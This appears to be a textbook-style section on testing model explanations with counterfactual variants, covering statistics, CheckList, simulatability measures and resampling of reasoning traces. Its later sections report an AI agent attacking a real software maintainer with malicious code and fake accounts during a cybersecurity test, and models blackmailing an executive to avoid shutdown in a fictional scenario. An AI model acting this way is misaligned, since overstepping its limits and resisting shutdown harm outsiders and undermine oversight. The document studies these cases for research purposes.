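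$$\hat p\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}},$$

which runs from 77% to 87%. The claim is refuted, and she can report the lower rate instead.

The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. If she had instead put ten adjectives into each of 20 sentence patterns, pairs with the same pattern would tend to succeed or fail together. With $m$ pairs per pattern and a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, $n$ pairs give only about as much information as $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. If $\rho$ were 0.5, her 200 pairs would be equivalent to about 36 independent ones, and the interval would widen to between 70% and 95%, so the same 82% would no longer refute the claim.

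Finally, she repeats the test on a different kind of text. If the probability falls far enough in 61 of 100 pairs from social-media posts, the interval is 51% to 71%, so she reports a separate figure for posts.

### Choosing changes that separate rival accounts

Even a rate of 99% would not show that the classifier handles negation. It might instead add a fixed amount to the score whenever it sees "not", or it might have learned common phrases like "not boring" as units. The table shows what each account predicts for the probability of a positive label.

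| Change | Handles negation | Adds a fixed amount for "not" | Has learned common phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not boring" becomes "boring" | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| "not boring" becomes "not soporific" | Little change | Little change | Falls |
| "funny" becomes "not funny" | Falls | Rises | Little change |

The obvious test, in the top row, cannot distinguish the three accounts. Adding "not" to praise separates them all, although a classifier that has learned "not funny" as a phrase would also pass that test. Listing the rival accounts before building variants is worthwhile because even a thousand more sentences like those in the top row would not distinguish them.

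### Templates, small edits and generated text

Two methods from 2020 made this kind of testing systematic. CheckList, by Ribeiro and colleagues, fills templates such as "The [thing] is not [adjective]" with words from lists. It has three types of test. A *minimum functionality test* uses simple sentences whose correct label is known. An *invariance test* makes a change that should not affect the output, such as swapping one person's name for another. A *directional expectation test* makes a change, such as removing "not", that should move the output in a particular direction. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

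Templates produce large numbers of rather similar sentences. To build *contrast sets*, Gardner and colleagues instead asked experts on each of ten datasets to edit its real test examples by hand, usually just enough to change the correct label. Models' performance was up to 25% lower on the edited examples than on the originals. The edited examples keep most of the variety of real text, but making them takes far more work than using templates.

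Language models can now write variants easily. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write new questions to test models' explanations, including ten for each explanation of a yes-or-no answer. GPT-3.5's questions were 68% more diverse than those from Polyjuice, an older tool that edits a sentence without using the explanation. But about 41% of the questions from the two models together could not test the explanation, because it did not imply any answer to them.

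Generated variants can go wrong in other ways. A language model may get the edit wrong. In the ExSum experiments, one negated "Tailored to entertain!" as "No tails!" Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that an existing method for generating variants produced medically inconsistent descriptions of breast cancer patients. They also warn that changing only one thing at a time misses effects that depend on a combination, and they caution against moving too far from the original.

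Chen and colleagues give an example of the last problem. A model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by giving their weights, and the variant asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The model's answer depends on what it has learned about dollar bills, which the explanation doesn't mention.

Mayne and colleagues avoid generated text by using real records that differ from the original in at most two features. This works well for tables of patients or employees, but it would be harder with film reviews because few real sentences are near-copies of one another.

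### Can a reader predict the next answer?

Many explanations of language models are now written in ordinary words, often by the model itself. They still create expectations, even though they don't give a score for "not" that someone could check. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to say that penguins can fly too.

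They call the extent to which readers can form correct expectations *counterfactual simulatability*. A reader sees an input $x$, the model's output and its explanation $e$, then infers the output for a changed input $x'$, written $h_e(x')$. Let $C$ be the set of changed inputs for which the explanation implies some answer, and $o_{x'}$ the model's actual output. The explanation's *precision* is the share of correct inferences:

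$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x'\in C}\mathbf{1}\left[h_e(x')=o_{x'}\right].$$

If a reader can infer answers to eight new questions and the model gives the inferred answer to six of them, the precision is 75%. A second measure, *generality*, is 1 minus the average similarity between the questions in $C$. An explanation about all birds has higher generality than one about eagles.

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, and had people read the explanations. Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. It did not clearly depend on whether the model wrote its reasoning before the answer or explained the answer afterwards. In one case, GPT-4 wrote that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork, but it answered no when asked whether pork belly would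 be hard to find there.

People's ratings of how convincing an explanation was were almost uncorrelated with its precision (0.012). Disagreement between raters cannot explain this, since their ratings correlated with one another (0.388). Training a model to give explanations that people like may therefore not make its behaviour easier to predict.

These precision figures lack a comparison. Someone who saw only the question and the answer, without the explanation, might also predict many of the model's other answers. Mayne and colleagues therefore have other language models play the reader and predict each answer twice, once without the explanation and once with it. They report the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

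$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it provides a third of the possible 30 points.

### What recent models reveal about themselves

Mayne and colleagues applied this measure to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with 7,000 pairs of questions on subjects such as heart disease, employees leaving their jobs and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy on average, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar comparison with both people and language models as readers, and Mayne and colleagues also describe its results as positive.

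Part of the remaining gap comes from randomness in the models' answers. For Qwen3-32B, the explanations provided 35.6% of the possible improvement. A predictor that always gave the model's most likely answer would have reached only 77.8%.

Roughly nine tenths of the gain seems to come from having any good explanation of the answer, rather than from the model's self-knowledge. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, the gain was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points smaller. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The gain shrank in all five families, so models' own explanations do contain some information about them that an outside model could not supply.

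The average also hides some bad cases. For 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, every predictor that read the explanation gave the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved and killed the men.

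Another approach is to have the model write the variant itself. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a check in which the model edits a sentence so that its own prediction should change, and the researchers feed the edited sentence back to see whether the prediction changes. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the success rate. The edits stayed close to the original sentences.

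Mayne and colleagues found no such clear trend with size among proprietary models. The two results may differ because the tasks differ. A model that writes its own variant has to find only one change that works, and it can choose an easy one. If it turns "The film is not boring." into "The film is boring." and the label flips, that only repeats the case in the top row of the earlier table. A reader who uses an explanation to predict other answers has to deal with changes that somebody else chose.

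### Comparing explanations across many inputs

Besides testing one explanation on many variants, a researcher can also compute explanations for many inputs and look for ones that recur. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) check whether such patterns depend on the particular sample. They collect images that a classifier treats the same way, such as ships it labels correctly, and split them at random into two halves.

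For each image, they look for the smallest sets of concepts that keep the label when they erase all the others from the network's internal representation. "Harbour" alone was enough for some ships. They also look for the smallest sets whose erasure changes the label. They then list up to five of the most common explanations in each half and compare the two lists by Jaccard similarity, as Franco and colleagues did with circuits. Two lists of five that share four explanations score 4/6, or 0.67. The measure is strict because two explanations that differ by one concept count as entirely different.

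The most common explanations were usually stable across the halves. There could be thousands of distinct explanations, but in most groups ten or fewer were enough to cover every image. Shorter explanations applied to more images than longer ones, and many explanations applied to only a few images. A researcher who explained one image could easily have picked one of these rare explanations, and comparing the halves would have revealed this.

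A stable explanation can still be strange. "Fairy" and "Coal" were among the explanations that covered the most images of annual crops. These might reflect odd behavior in the classifier or flaws in the method, which uses a second model to help name concepts. Both halves also come from the same collection, so their agreement does not show that an explanation would hold for a different kind of image. The researcher with the film reviews could use the same check to see whether "not" is often the top word in both halves of her data, but she would still need the social-media posts to test whether the pattern holds there.

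Averaging explanations over a dataset can hide groups that the model treats differently. *CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small decision tree that predicts a disease from age and family history. On average, age matters more than family history. But both features matter for young patients with a strong family history, only age matters for young or middle-aged patients with a weak one, and neither matters for the oldest patients.

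Simply averaging the scores within each group does not quite solve the problem, because methods like SHAP and LIME also run the model on data from outside the group. Two models that treat a group identically can then get different explanations for it. CohEx works around this in four steps:

1. Choose some inputs at random as centres, and put every other input in the group of its nearest centre.
2. Compute each input's attribution scores again, using only its own group as background data.
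3. Redraw the groups so that inputs in the same group have similar scores.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the groups stop improving, then start again from other random centres and keep the best result.

This produces a set of explanations, each with a stated group of inputs it applies to. But using only the group as background can hide the effect of features that all its members share. If every sentence in a group contains "not" and SHAP fills gaps only from that group, "not" is never missing, so its score is zero. The scores would explain why the classifier treats members of the group differently from one another, but not how "not" affects all of them.

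### Replaying an incident with the facts changed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used variants to test an explanation of a serious incident. In July 2026, it was running a cybersecurity challenge on AI agents that had access to the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

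In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", so a possible explanation is that it attacked because it had wrongly concluded that they were simulated characters in the exercise.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the run from just before the attack. On long tasks, an agent works from a summary of what it has done so far, so the researchers could change the information it had by editing the summary. They added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Another program simulated the internet's responses, so nothing the agent did could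 reach anyone. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification, and separately asked Mythos 5 direct questions about the maintainer.

If a factual mistake had caused the attack, enough clarifications should have stopped it. About four clarifications were enough for Mythos 5 to say more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but adding clarifications did not change the rate of attacks. With all 16, the attack continued in all 25 replays, which would be quite unlikely if the true rate were below about 89%. (The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it.) The number fell only when they added a section that explicitly said not to attack. The drop, to 3 of 25, was large, although with a sample of 25 the true rate could be anywhere between about 3% and 31%.

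The replays rule out a simple lack of information as the explanation for the attack. The attack also did not depend on misleading words such as "persona" in the original summary, since the researchers replaced those words in every replay. The idea of a simulation may still have played a part, because Mythos 5 often still argued that the maintainer was simulated, usually for reasons that did not support the conclusion. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it pointed in 90% of its answers to a project file written for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers have such a file, so it is equally consistent with a real maintainer and a simulated one.

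Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this was motivated reasoning, because every clearly invalid argument they found favoured continuing the task. They suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its work, but acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is indirect.

They then tested a broader claim on 100 new simulated scenarios in which the obvious way to solve a challenge had failed. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and six other models in 0% to 8%. So the behaviour was not limited to one transcript, but all the scenarios were cybersecurity challenges. The low rates are also hard to interpret, because newer Anthropic models more often suspected that the scenario was a test of their alignment. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning correctly identified the responses it was getting as fabricated.

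The wording of the direct question also mattered. When asked whether an attack would harm a real person, six of seven models often attacked despite having said that it would. When asked whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between what they said and did. A researcher who had tried only one wording would have reported a different result.

### Resampling instead of rewriting

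Järviniemi and colleagues wrote their clarifications by hand. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to be cautious about handwritten edits to a model's reasoning. Before answering, many current models write out a *reasoning trace*, a series of steps in words. The same prompt can produce a different trace each time, so a single trace is one sample from many, even though it looks like an explanation of the answer.

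In one of their tests, a fictional company is about to shut down an AI assistant. The assistant has learned from emails that the executive in charge is having an affair, and some models blackmail him. These models' traces sometimes include sentences about self-preservation, which a reader would naturally take as the motive.

To test a sentence, Macar and colleagues cut the trace just before it and let the model continue 100 times. Deleting the sentence once is not enough, because the model may express the same idea later. They therefore keep resampling until the idea stays out of the whole trace, and compare how often the model then chooses blackmail or some other response. They measure the effect by

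$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[p(\text{response}\mid\text{idea absent})\;\|\;p(\text{response}\mid\text{sentence present})\right],$$

which is zero when the two sets of responses have the same frequencies.

In four models, removing the idea of self-preservation had almost no effect (about 0.001 to 0.003). It was also the easiest kind of idea to remove, taking one to four attempts. Sentences about planning the blackmail had more effect. The stated motive therefore seems to have contributed little to the blackmail in this scenario, though Macar and colleagues caution that something like self-preservation could influence a model without appearing in its words.

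They also compared ways of adding a sentence, such as one expressing doubt about the plan. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other traces barely changed the blackmail rate. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and some stopped the blackmail entirely. Models often ignored the handwritten text or soon contradicted it. Deleting words in attribution methods causes a similar problem, because unnatural input can distort the measured effect.

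AISI's clarifications may therefore have had less effect than if Mythos 5 had discovered the same facts itself. They still changed its answers to direct questions.

Resampling can also find influences that a trace never mentions. Macar and colleagues took 40 exam questions on which a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B, made a model more likely to choose a wrong answer. For each question, they found a trace that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the first few sentences of that trace, and let it continue. The model chose the hinted answer more often as they kept more of the trace, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint's influence was spread across the trace rather than contained in one false sentence, so a reader looking for a lie would probably have missed it.

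The main drawback of resampling is that each sentence takes a hundred or more runs. It also only samples different responses to one prompt, so testing a claim about other prompts requires running those prompts too.

### Differences nobody thought of

Variants can test only the differences somebody thought to include. The researcher with the film reviews varied the adjective and the source of the text. She would not learn that "not" loses its effect when written as "isn't" unless she tried it. Generating variants with a language model widens the range, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that theirs probably missed some relevant questions. Canizales and colleagues could find only explanations made of the 150 to 300 concepts in their vocabularies.

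Random sampling from real text is a partial remedy, because the samples differ in ways that nobody listed. It works only for differences that are fairly common in that text, and for a rare event there may be no collection to sample from. AISI's replays all began partway through the same run, and each of its 100 new scenarios began with a summary of failed attempts, so neither experiment can show how much those earlier failures contributed to the attacks.
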